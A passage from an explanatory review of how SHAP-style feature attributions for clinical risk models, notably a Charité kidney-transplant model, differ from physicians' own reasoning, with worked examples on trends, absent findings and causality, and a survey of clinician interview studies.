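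Even the most frequent feature appeared in fewer than one list in five. If every list had five entries, the ten most frequent features made up only 739 of the 3,600 entries. No other feature can have appeared more than 48 times, so at least 60 others must have made up the rest. The features the physicians saw therefore varied widely from patient to patient.

Body size is the strangest entry. It presumably means the patient's height, since the German word for height translates literally as "body size", and it is hard to see why height would predict a rejection or an infection within 90 days. Roller and colleagues consider it irrelevant. They observe that it tends to appear with low-risk predictions and suspect a fault in how the software extracted the local features, not in the model itself. This could easily happen if no feature has much effect on the score when a patient's risk is low. The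 software must still list five features, so small effects or noise in the method would determine which ones the physician sees.

Two details in the published figures support this suspicion. First, months since transplantation and number of transplantations dominate the global list for graft loss, but neither is among the ten most frequent local features, so each can have appeared in at most 48 of the 240 lists for that endpoint. This is a large discrepancy for the two most important inputs, even though a feature can matter overall and still contribute little for a patient with an average value. Second, 120 patients and three endpoints give only 360 different predictions, so the 720 lists presumably cover each prediction twice, once for each round. If both lists for each prediction were identical, all ten totals would be even, but five are odd. Perhaps the extraction method gave different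 lists for the same prediction, as methods that rely on random sampling do, though a counting error would have the same effect.

Height may also be on the list for a legitimate reason. Muscle produces creatinine, so a tall, muscular patient can have a higher value with equally good kidneys, and a tree might use height to adjust for this. Someone with access to the model could test whether it uses height by replacing the patient's height with other patients' heights and running the model again. A large change in the score would mean that it does, and the developers would then have to ask whether it should. If the score hardly changed, the mention of body size would be an artefact of how the list was produced.

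Some physicians took the lists seriously. For *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 physicians who had tested the system. One of those who used the model as a second opinion checked whether she had overlooked any of the points that it "found important". A physician who does this and finds "body size" on the list cannot tell whether it is a clue she missed or just noise.

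### Where the lists and the notes overlap

The physicians' notes and the model's lists overlap considerably. Both include creatinine, CRP, the time since transplantation, and recent infections or rejections, and the frequencies are similar. The last and mean creatinine values together appeared 147 times in the local lists and mean CRP 59 times, while the physicians mentioned creatinine 176 times and CRP 65 times. These counts are not quite comparable, because one note can mention creatinine twice, and the dashboard may have influenced half of the notes.

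Several of the terms the physicians used most often have no counterpart in the published lists: immunosuppression, protein in the urine, donor-specific antibodies and, above all, "stable". Roller and colleagues report that drugs sometimes appeared on the dashboard, but not often enough to reach the top ten.

Roller and colleagues report that the model's explanations also included mean laboratory values, body temperature and weight, which the physicians had not mentioned. They are sceptical about weight, because a rapid gain can be a bad sign in a kidney patient but a doctor can learn little from a single reading. They find the means more plausible, because a patient's creatinine may naturally run higher than other people's, and an average over time gives the model something like a personal norm.

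### Counting tests instead of reading them

Two features in the global lists describe what the hospital did. The number of laboratory values in the last 60 days ranks fifth for rejection, and the number of days since the last laboratory value ranks second for infection. No physician would justify a score of 70 by citing frequent recent blood tests, but Roller and colleagues think such features may carry real information, because many examinations imply that the treating physician thought the patient might be seriously ill. Transplant patients at the Charité normally come in three or four times a year, so six sets of blood tests in two months probably mean that someone was worried about the patient. The tests are in the database even if nobody recorded that concern.

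Research on other patients supports this reading. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of that kind) predicted survival three years later. Timing or result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those.

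Their example is the white blood cell count, which rises in many infections and falls in some serious diseases. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal count survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was higher even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely draw blood at 4 am from someone who seems well. The interval between tests had an even larger effect. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken within a day of the previous test, but above 95% after an abnormal count taken at least a year after the previous test. Having some other tests was associated with better survival. For example, patients who had a cholesterol test were more likely to survive than those who had none, because doctors order it at routine check-ups.

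Agniel and colleagues used very simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their figures don't show how much timing adds to a model with hundreds of other inputs. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, which predicted complications within two years for patients with two types of cancer. Their full model reached a mean AUC-ROC of 0.734, while a model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649. The laboratory values improved the predictions, but the model without them still did much better than guessing, although the researchers had tried to limit this effect by keeping only routine tests and averaging repeated tests from the same day.

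Sicker patients also have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of general health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

A test count resembles the priest's visit that predicted death in intensive care, because part of the risk score may reflect a colleague's opinion. If the physician ordered the tests herself, the score may partly reflect her own opinion, and she might take a score that matches her judgment as independent confirmation of it. The count also depends on local habits. If the hospital decided to test every patient monthly, the counts would change without any change in the patients' health.

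Roller and colleagues suggest that the model's count of laboratory values indirectly reflects what a physician would point out, namely that some values are "borderline" and need another look. That is plausible when a borderline value prompted the extra tests. But a doctor may also order tests because a patient sounded ill on the telephone, and then there may be no borderline value. A program that translated "many recent tests" into "borderline values" would sometimes report a finding that did not exist.

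### Three sources of the gap

The test counts show why it isn't enough to observe that a list and a note differ, because they can differ for three reasons that need different remedies.

Sometimes the physicians had information that the model lacked. They could read the whole file, for example, while the model had no detailed information about hospital stays. If a physician inferred from an old letter that a patient was nonadherent, no explanation method could have shown this on the dashboard, because the patient's nonadherence had no influence on the score. The remedy is to give the model more inputs or to tell physicians plainly what information the model lacks.

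In other cases, the physicians and the model had the same information but used it differently. The physicians could see the dates of all the blood tests, but only the model treated the number of tests as a reason. Rewriting the explanation in a doctor's language would do harm here because it would hide what the score depends on. If the pattern is sound, the physician needs to know about it and understand what it means. If it is an accident of the data, the developers should remove the feature and retrain the model. The physicians and the model detected partly different patients at risk, so some of these differences are probably in substance, not just wording.

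The mildest differences are in how a fact is expressed. "CRP outside the norm" on the dashboard means nearly the same as "CRP elevated" in a note, and a physician would report a body temperature of 36.8 °C as "no fever". Better wording is enough to remove these differences.

It can be hard to tell which source is responsible. Suppose a note reads "creatinine rising" and the dashboard shows "last creatinine value: 2.0". The trees may have combined the last value with the previous one, in which case the model used the rise but the dashboard didn't show it. Or they may have used only the last value, in which case a sentence about a rise would misdescribe the model. The note and the dashboard would look the same either way. To find out, a developer would have to lower the previous value to 1.2, then raise it to 2.8, and see whether the score changed.

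The published comparison does not separate the sources either. Roller and colleagues compared the most frequent terms in all the notes with the most frequent features in all the lists, but did not match reasons patient by patient. Creatinine could top both tallies even if the physicians mentioned it for one half of the patients and the model listed it for the other half. The similar totals for creatinine and CRP are therefore weak evidence that the physicians and the model agreed about any particular patient.

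According to the paper, the model's relevant features will be released with the notes, which might allow a better comparison. If the files link each list of features to its patient and endpoint, a researcher could count how often a note mentions something from that patient's list and how often it mentions something from another patient's list for the same endpoint. Only the amount by which the first figure exceeds the second would show agreement about the individual patient. The 360 notes from the round without the dashboard would make the fairer test. Such a study could measure the gap but only partly explain it, because the patients' records are not public, so nobody can check what the physician had read.

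## Why does a list of weighted features leave out trends, negations and interpretations?

A rise in creatinine that a physician would mention can be missing from the model's list of features for three reasons. The model's inputs may not include it. The attribution method may split it across several columns of the input table, because it assigns a single number to each column. Or the display may omit it, usually because the screen has room for only five lines. Developers need to know which of these happened, because a better display cannot restore a trend that the attribution method has split up. All the worked examples below are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

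### Trends

Suppose that a model estimates the risk of rejection, in per cent, as 10 + 40 × (latest creatinine − previous creatinine). The estimate depends only on the change, so a patient whose creatinine is high but steady gets 10%. Suppose also that both values average 1.5 mg/dl. Because the model is linear, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for features treated as independent. In that case, adding a feature changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features were added before it.

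| Patient | Previous value | Latest value | Estimated risk | Credit to latest value | Credit to previous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rising | 1.4 | 1.9 | 30% | +16 | +4 |
| B, stable | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10% | +16 | −16 |
| C, rising | 1.0 | 1.5 | 30% | 0 | +20 |
| D, falling | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2% | +16 | −24 |

A is getting worse, B is stable and D is improving, yet all three have the entry "latest creatinine 1.9: +16". On a screen that shows only the factors raising the risk, this entry would come first for all three. C has the same rise and the same estimate as A, but its latest value gets no credit, and the explanation attributes the increased risk to a low earlier value instead. Every number in the table is correct. A doctor who sees both values can work out the trend from them, but the credits are more likely to confuse her than to help.

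The +16 for the stable patient comes from treating the features as independent. To measure what a latest value of 1.9 contributes alone, the method combines it with previous values from other patients. Those average 1.5, so the model's inputs show an average rise of 0.4 that never happened. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), which adapts SHAP to predictions of survival over time, such sampling may also miss how the model depends on earlier observations.

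The method can instead fill in the previous values that are typical of patients whose latest value is 1.9. If both values follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, B's credits shrink to +1.6 and −1.6, while A's become +10.6 and +9.4. This separates the two patients much better, though neither number means "rising". However, this variant can credit a feature the model never uses. In one example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), such a feature gets as much credit as one the model does use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend using the independent version by default for tabular data and discussing the other when columns are structurally related, as two successive results of one blood test surely are.

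The choice of version also matters outside toy examples. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* analyses a mortgage-default model in which one group of features raised a customer's estimate more than any other group did under the version that respects correlations, but lowered it more than any other under the standard version. The paper proposes adding up the credits of closely related features and showing only the sum. A's creatinine would then get +20 and B's would get 0 under either version. This removes the false alarm for the stable patient, but "creatinine: +20" could just as well mean that the level is high.

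Models for intensive care often read the whole series of measurements, so the explanation is a map with a cell for every variable at every time. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) tested 14 explanation methods on a model that predicts circulatory failure from 231 features recorded every five minutes for a week. The map for one patient has 465,696 cells. The methods based on SHAP or on gradients (how steeply the output responds to a small change in an input) gave most of the credit to the current moment and almost none to the earlier hours. The maps also changed markedly within five minutes, although the patient was in circulatory failure throughout.

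Yadav and Subbian examined only two patients, and a map that jumps about isn't necessarily wrong, because the model's output may really depend on the latest reading. They favour methods that make the map smoother over time, but these might also hide real jumps in the model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that most methods score each cell separately, so a clinician learns which measurements mattered but not what pattern they formed.

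If a model receives only the latest value, no explanation could truthfully mention a trend, because the model's inputs don't contain one. In the creatinine example, the model had both values and used only their difference, so it was the explanation method that lost the trend. A display that cut the second line would have hidden the only remaining clue to it.

### Absent symptoms

Suppose fever adds 30 points to the estimated risk of infection and 5% of patients have a fever. Fever then contributes 1.5 points to the average estimate. SHAP measures each patient against that average, so it assigns +28.5 points to having a fever and −1.5 to not having one. If five other features each contribute more than 1.5 points, "no fever" drops off a top-five list. The rarer a symptom is, the closer to zero the value SHAP assigns to its absence, even if the symptom would raise the risk a lot.

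These small reductions can add up. A patient with none of ten such symptoms has an estimate 15 points lower than the average patient's. The list may leave out all ten, whereas a doctor would write "no signs of infection".

Her "no fever" also implies a different comparison, perhaps with patients whose CRP has risen. If half of them had a fever and the developers used them as the background, the same model would assign −15 to the absence of fever. The limit therefore comes partly from the baseline, which is a setting of the method, and partly from the length of the list.

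Doctors call relevant findings that are absent "pertinent negatives". A marking guide in *MedCEG* (2025), a project on medical reasoning by language models, gives the example of a patient with an apparent heart attack. The patient has no leg swelling and no pain on breathing, which makes a clot in the lungs much less likely. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) argued that explanation methods for neural networks had overlooked such absences, and built a method that looks for what must stay absent for the model's answer to stay the same. They tested it on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity, but not on clinical risk scores.

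Asking how the estimate would change if an absent symptom were present gives a much larger number than SHAP does. For a patient without a fever, adding one would raise the estimate by 30 points, while SHAP gives its absence only −1.5. Roller and colleagues suggest such a test, but they point out that the number of absent things is unlimited, so somebody has to pick the relevant ones. Ranking absences by the size of their effect would not work, because "no cardiac arrest" and "no septic shock" would top the list for nearly everyone.

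### Absent or not recorded

A zero in the fever column may mean that a nurse measured a normal temperature or that nobody entered one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of reasoning in language models, counts a missing fact as a "no" only if the record is complete for exactly the question at hand, and otherwise treats the answer as "unknown". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, also distinguishes a symptom the patient denies from one nobody asked about, and a diagnosis doctors have not ruled out from one that is absent. A column of zeros and ones would lose these distinctions.

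Missing blood tests raise the same problem, because many models need a number in every column. Suppose each mg/l of CRP adds 0.4 points to the risk and the average CRP is 25 mg/l. If the developers fill in a missing CRP with the average, its credit is zero. If they use a normal value of 3, its credit is −8.8, and the screen may show a reassuring result for a test that nobody ordered. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) examines how different ways of filling in missing values affect Shapley values.

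Filling in normal values can still be sensible. *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of an early-warning score for hospital patients, found that the score predicted better with normal values filled in than with statistical estimates of the missing values. A missing test often does suggest a normal result. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of cholesterol in general practice, which a doctor may not have measured because the patient's risk seemed low. The decision to test is also informative, as with the test counts in the Charité model. In the early-warning study, adding a column that recorded whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests raised the AUC-ROC of a model based on vital signs and age from 0.831 to 0.849.

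The inputs must record the difference between "normal" and "not measured", for example in a second column that shows whether anyone did the test. If the developers merged the two before training, then to avoid misleading physicians, the display would have to mark which values they had filled in.

### What happens to "no rejection"

In a model with single-word features, "no rejection" and "acute rejection" both put a 1 in the "rejection" column. Suppose the word occurs in 100 patients' records. Forty of these patients have had a rejection and face a 50% risk of another. The other 60 have "no rejection" in their records and face a 5% risk. If the model's only input is whether the word occurs, its best estimate is 23% for all 100. If the average risk across all patients is lower than that, the list will show "rejection" as raising the risk even for a patient whose record contains "no rejection".

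A separate column for "no" would not help much, since the word may belong to "no fever". Even word order can be a weak guide. *NILE* (2013), which describes a program for reading clinical text, includes the sentence "No filling defects are seen to suggest pulmonary embolism", which denies a clot in the lungs. With "suggesting" in place of "to suggest", the sentence affirms one. (The second version makes little medical sense, but the grammar is clear.)

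With better inputs, the same problem arises in the attribution method instead. Suppose a language model reads the whole phrase "no rejection" correctly. It estimates the risk at 10% without the phrase, 5% with it, 50% with "rejection" alone and 10% with "no" alone. Shapley's rule then gives +17.5 percentage points to "rejection" and −22.5 to "no". A display that colours each word by its credit would mark "rejection" as raising this patient's risk, although the phrase lowered the model's estimate. Sarpong and Commey say the chief difficulty in attributing predictions from text is that credit for single words ignores how the words combine.

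### Norms and overall judgements

A laboratory value is "above the norm" only relative to a reference range, which can depend on the patient's age, sex and own earlier values. SHAP instead compares each value with those of the background patients, who may be far from healthy. If the average creatinine in a transplant clinic is 1.5 mg/dl and each mg/dl adds 20 points to the risk, SHAP assigns a value of 1.4 a contribution of −2 points. This lowers the risk estimate, although a doctor would call 1.4 elevated in most people.

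A model can also learn a reference range that doesn't appear in its explanation. Suppose the upper limit for creatinine is 1.1 for women and 1.3 for men, and a tree model gives a risk of 30% to anyone above the limit for their sex and 10% to everyone else. Half of the background patients are women, and half of each sex have a creatinine of 1.0 and half 1.2. The average estimate is 15%. For a woman with 1.2 it is 30%, and Shapley's rule attributes 7.5 percentage points of the increase to her creatinine and 7.5 to her sex. A physician would write "creatinine above the norm", which is the condition the model applied, but the list shows creatinine and sex as separate reasons.

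In this case the limit comes from the method. It would come from the inputs if the model had never received the patient's sex or her earlier values. A display could print the reference range next to the value, as laboratory reports do, which would be useful and take little effort. But the range would then be a fact about the patient, and readers might wrongly assume that the model had used it. Roller and colleagues think that software could apply reference ranges as rules. They are more cautious about going from "inside the norm" to "good", because that step turns a fact into an interpretation and can introduce new errors.

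"Fit patient" is harder still, because it sums up many facts. A patient might have 20 small signs of good health that each lower the risk estimate by 1 point, and five minor problems that each raise it by 2. The estimate would be 10 points below average, but a top-five list would contain only the five problems, so the doctor would see only reasons to worry beside a reassuring score. This is largely a problem with the display, and showing the combined effect of the 20 healthy signs would help. It would not help with anything missing from the table, such as a remark in an old discharge letter that the patient has been on a cycling holiday.

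### Causes and signs

In the Charité notes, annotators separated risk factors from symptoms. Attributions don't make this distinction, and calculating them more carefully would not add it. A table in which fever and infection tend to occur together could arise whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection. The trained model would be the same in both cases, and so would any attribution calculated from the model and the table.

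Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simulation, blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × the grams of carbohydrate eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise, and 15% of patients have the disease. A glucose of 135 after 60 grams of carbohydrate means the probability of diabetes is about two in three. After 85 grams, the same glucose means a probability below 5%, because breakfast accounts for most of the rise above 85. The Shapley value of a large breakfast is therefore negative. This is right for prediction, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

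The effect can also make a real risk factor look protective. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, a high body-mass index gets a negative Shapley value for type 2 diabetes, although obesity is known to raise the risk. This happens because the model also includes glucose and average blood sugar, and a high body mass can explain part of a rise in both without diabetes. A doctor who saw a high body-mass index listed as lowering risk would probably think the model was broken.

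Martin and Haufe's own variant removes both anomalies by using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It requires knowing that graph in advance and becomes impractical to compute with many features. It also still gives credit to glucose, a consequence of diabetes, without labeling it as one. Another causal variant they discuss gives no credit to features that are only consequences of the disease, so fever could never appear in an explanation of a current infection, although a doctor would want it listed and labeled as a symptom.

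Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, instead try to infer the causal graph from the data, and they report that their method gives less credit to features that are merely correlated with the outcome. Martin and Haufe object that one cannot generally identify causes from observations alone. The fever example suggests they are right, at least where no outside knowledge helps.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a commercial example similar to the asthma case described earlier. Customers who use a software product more report more faults and are also more likely to renew their subscriptions. SHAP therefore gives fault reports a positive value, even though encountering a fault makes a customer less likely to renew.

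Feature attributions also don't show when a risk score depends on treatment the patient has yet to receive. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares two men in their early eighties in intensive care after bypass surgery. Both had a very low predicted risk of death. A model of future treatment predicted that one was much more likely to need a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to support his blood pressure, and he did go on to have the more complicated stay. His low score probably depended on him getting this care, so a doctor who withheld treatment because the risk looked low could make the score wrong.

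### Adding a column for the trend

Developers can solve much of this by giving the model a column for each trend that matters. With a column "change in creatinine" in place of the two separate values, the model from the first example becomes 10 + 40 × change. The average change is zero, so patient A gets "creatinine up by 0.5: +20" and patient B gets 0. The explanation is faithful, matches what a physician would write, and requires no new attribution method. The same approach works for "above the norm for her sex". It can even work for overall judgements. For example, one input to the falls model of Yan and colleagues was a category from the electronic Frailty Index, an existing grading of general frailty.

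But a suitable column doesn't guarantee a suitable explanation. The Charité model had features for rises and falls, yet none appears in the published lists of its most important global features or its most frequent local ones. Trends may have mattered little to that model, or the trees may have rebuilt them from the last two values. To illustrate the second possibility, if the table contains the change as well as both values, the model 10 + 20 × (latest − previous) + 20 × change makes exactly the same predictions as before, but Patient A's list now shows +8 for the latest value, +2 for the previous one and +10 for the change. Developers who want a clear explanation may have to remove columns as well as add them.

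A feature that represents a trend also needs a period fixed in advance. A patient with creatinine values of 1.2 in January, 1.3 in April, 2.0 in July and 1.8 in September has improved since July but is much worse than in January. A physician chooses the period that suits the case and may mention both. Roller and colleagues note that nobody knows how long the period should be and that it may depend on the task. Building a column for every plausible period and every laboratory value would bring back the problem of overlapping features.

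The number of feature combinations grows even faster. Yan and colleagues point out that 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and the roughly 300 features of the Charité model form about 44,850. Software can search these pairs. Yan and colleagues used SHAP to find 221 useful ones for their falls model, and these raised its C-index (the counterpart of AUC-ROC for events over time) from 0.805 to 0.811, a real but small gain. Many such pairs, for example age with antipsychotic drugs, have no short clinical name that a list could use.

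The approach does not work for absences. A column called "no fever" would contain a 1 for 95% of patients and have a coefficient of −30, so its contribution for a patient without a fever would still be −1.5. Renaming the column improves the wording but leaves the absence just as low on the list.

To cover causes, the developers could ask nephrologists to label every feature as a risk factor or a symptom. The label depends on the endpoint, so 300 features and three endpoints would require 900 labels, which is tedious but possible. Some features, such as the number of laboratory values in the last 60 days, would fit neither label.

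## What do clinicians say is missing when they are shown feature-based explanations?

In the Charité notes, physicians had to support their own estimates. In interviews and surveys, researchers have instead asked clinicians what they think of a model's explanation. Clinicians in several countries ask for trends, normal ranges and more about the patient as a whole, which fits the notes well. But many also like feature lists, and they usually put SHAP near the top when they have to rank several kinds of explanation.

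### Toronto, 2019: a request for feature lists

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They had no working system to show, so they described hypothetical situations. In one, an alarm warns of cardiac arrest within minutes, but the clinician had no such worry about the patient. In the other, a triage score puts a child who looks well into the high-risk group.

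The clinicians repeatedly said they would want to know which features had driven the output. They could then compare the basis for the output with their own judgement, especially when the two differed. They also thought an explanation would help them justify a decision to patients and colleagues, which is a different purpose from understanding how the model works.

Clinicians wanted more than a list of features. Those in intensive care wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction. Others asked how certain the model was and which parts of the patient's history were missing from its data. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that a correctly listed feature can still be useless. Age may be an important feature, but highlighting it doesn't help if the team would do the same thing for a patient of any age.

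The interview guide probably encouraged some of these answers. One question was whether the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful, and few clinicians would probably say no. All ten were also familiar with machine-learning tools. The interviews are good evidence that the idea of a feature list appealed to clinicians, but they could not show how useful a real list would be.

### The case for SHAP

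Later researchers put real explanations in front of clinicians. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals (12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist) about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Everyone saw the same patient and the same prediction, based on seven laboratory values, with three explanations:

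- a SHAP bar chart
- a table of counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the patient's values that would change the prediction
- an "anchor", a short rule giving the conditions that are enough for the prediction, in this case on two laboratory values

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first. Ten said it agreed with their own clinical reasoning, and one cardiologist said they would also have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most. Seven were at first unsure what the SHAP values meant, but a brief explanation usually resolved this.

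Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used a model from the ALFABETO project that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs a hospital bed. Ten clinicians in Pavia, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine, each judged ten real cases. For each case they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that imitates the model for similar patients, and a Bayesian network, a separate model that links the features in a diagram of probabilities. The infectious-disease group preferred SHAP in 72% of its choices, while the emergency group preferred SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. The paper describes these as percentages of clinicians, but with five people in each group they must refer to each group's 50 case ratings. Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked, and each averaged about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30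 on a tree.

In Dutch interviews for *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) showed a toy example to 11 clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery and psychology. The example came with feature importance, counterfactuals and a set of rules, and most of the clinicians preferred feature importance because they could take it in at a glance. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations mean ratings between 3.60 and 4.60, apparently out of 5. The highest rating was for how well the important features fitted clinical experience.

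These findings are consistent enough to take seriously. Clinicians don't find SHAP charts baffling, at least when the charts show features they use every day. But the explanations matched their expectations partly because of how the researchers chose their examples. Haas and colleagues showed a single case, and two experienced cardiologists had checked it and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. The cases shown to physicians at the Charité were not screened this way, and their dashboard listed body size more often than any other feature. A fairer test of whether SHAP matches clinicians' expectations would use a random sample of patients, including those whose feature lists look odd.

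### Trends and normal ranges

Haas and colleagues also asked what was missing. Ten participants made favourable comments about the completeness of the SHAP chart and five made critical ones. A heart-failure nurse said that it would be complete if it included normal ranges. A cardiologist said that for several parameters "the trajectory matters more than a single value", and gave a steep rise as an example. Another cardiologist wanted to see the change from the patient's starting value. A risk of 83% meant little to that cardiologist, but a tenfold increase in risk would be a reason to phone the patient at once.

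These requests come from another specialty, but they resemble two of the patterns in the Charité notes, comparisons with a norm and descriptions of tendencies. Adding normal ranges would only require a change to the display. Adding trends would require a new model, because the developers trained this one on individual laboratory results, not series over time.

The counterfactual table showed three alternative versions of the patient, one in each row, but six of the 15 participants at first read the rows as measurements taken one after another. The layout may have caused this mistake, but one would also expect it from people who are used to reading a table of laboratory values as a history.

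Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found the same wish in Australian intensive care. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. Ten of the 14 preferred information they could act on, such as physiological trends, to routine figures. One nurse gave the example of length of stay, which adds little because everyone knows that patients who stay longer are at greater risk.

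Three participants wanted the tool to suggest what was wrong with the patient. A nurse said that it should name possible sepsis, where the existing display would only point to a temperature or a heart rate. Like the interpretations in the Charité notes, this requires a judgement about several values together. But a model that predicts an early-warning alarm may not have distinguished sepsis from bleeding. If it has not, showing "sepsis" would add a new diagnosis rather than explain the model's prediction.

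In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians compared three displays for a model that predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube, and found a SHAP heatmap the most useful. All three displays included time, so the comparison doesn't show how much clinicians would miss it in a plain list.

### The patient behind the data

Many of the other requests are for information the model did not have. Nine of the 14 Australian participants wanted context such as the patient's history and other illnesses, which in children's wards could include the parents' concerns. Some of the Dutch clinicians spoke of "soft features", meaning the wishes, beliefs and preferences that can lead to different decisions for two patients with identical data. One of the two clinicians in the Pavia think-aloud study, an infectious-disease specialist, missed being able to meet the patient.

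Samhammer and colleagues interviewed seven senior and seven junior physicians who had tested the Charité system. These physicians said much the same, stressing the first impression of a patient, the need for an overall picture, and the things that patients tell nurses but not doctors. The clinicians in Toronto had already asked in 2019 for a plain statement of what the model lacked. A line such as "this score does not take discharge letters into account" takes almost no effort to add and is true for every patient.

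Clinicians also want information that SHAP values do not provide, to help them decide how far to trust the score. Six of the Australian participants asked for the level of certainty or for warnings about possible bias. In five of the Dutch interviews, the clinicians brought up the model's background without being asked, such as the data behind it and how its developers had tested it.

Several of the Charité physicians wanted more explanation of how the system had reached its assessment. Suggestions included having it point to relevant research and letting users influence which parameters it took into account. The physicians accepted that nobody could make every step of the calculation comprehensible, and cared more about clinical studies showing that the system works. But they would still have to explain its results to patients, and they thought bare figures would seem untrustworthy.

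### A list that few clinicians could check

Developers were building a tool to detect cachexia early in patients with lung cancer. Cachexia is a dangerous loss of muscle and often fat, and the tool would look for it in PET/CT scans, which combine an image of the body's structure with one of its metabolism. In 13 interviews, clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany were asked what kind of explanation would help. They most often asked for the features behind the decision.

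The interviewers then showed the 13 clinicians a SHAP list for an imaginary patient, with entries such as the pancreas and particular muscles. Seven said that they were familiar with the features, but several of them knew little more than the names. Ten said that they could not use the list to judge whether the tool was right. Only two said that they could, and both were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but don't treat these patients or have to explain the results to them.

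This contrasts sharply with the heart-failure study, which used the same method. Cardiologists have known for years what a high NT-proBNP means, so they can supply everything the bar leaves out. Oncologists have no such background for the volume of a thigh or hip muscle on a scan, so they need a comparison with a norm to tell whether the value is high.

### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same alert. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm as the top factor, but the second method did not include it among its three factors. For another patient, both methods included the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

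The participants were mostly untroubled. Six said they trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. Twelve saw the explanation mainly as a prompt to go and review the patient, using everything else they knew about the case. The reasons hardly need to be right for that purpose, since a nurse who goes to the bedside because of a supposedly high heart rate will also notice that the patient is struggling to breathe.

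Clinicians showed this tolerance in an exercise where every alert was correct, because the researchers had chosen the cases that way. On a real ward, nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct, and one of the main purposes of an explanation is to help clinicians find out. Clinicians who don't mind wrong reasons behind a correct alert might feel differently if the same reasons had persuaded them to believe a false one.

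### How a list can be liked and still be incomplete

One of the German cardiologists praised the SHAP chart because a bar chart immediately shows what matters, but complained that a probability is not very informative without its change over time. These views are compatible. Suppose, for example, that the chart for a patient with heart failure lists NT-proBNP first, creatinine second and haemoglobin third. A cardiologist approves because she would have looked at the same three values. Her own note might read: "NT-proBNP doubled since May, creatinine stable, no swelling of the legs, frail." The chart includes NT-proBNP and creatinine but doesn't show that one doubled and the other was stable, and it omits the legs and the frailty. She can still like the chart because it takes a few seconds to read and she can fill in the rest from the patient's file.

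A ranking only shows which of the available explanations people like best, and none of the comparisons in Germany, Pavia or the Netherlands included a justification written in sentences. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, included one when they surveyed 32 US clinicians, about three-quarters of them nurses, about a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Fifteen ranked a language model's written reasons first, and 12 ranked LIME first, shown as highlighted words in the note. One participant said the choice depended on time, because highlighting is quicker but the written reasons go deeper. Hou and Wang had removed obviously wrong or irrelevant examples beforehand, so the survey showed both formats at their best.

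Ratings are even less likely to reveal an omission. The clinicians in Pavia rated whether each explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped them decide. An explanation can score well on both and still lack something the clinicians weren't asked about. Two clinicians rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods.

Some clinicians found feature lists too simple. One of the Dutch interviewees asked, "is it really then that simple?", and another found such an explanation of a complex decision almost unbelievable. Röber and colleagues warn that an experienced clinician may dismiss a simple explanation, while one who already agrees with it may take it as confirmation and stop thinking.

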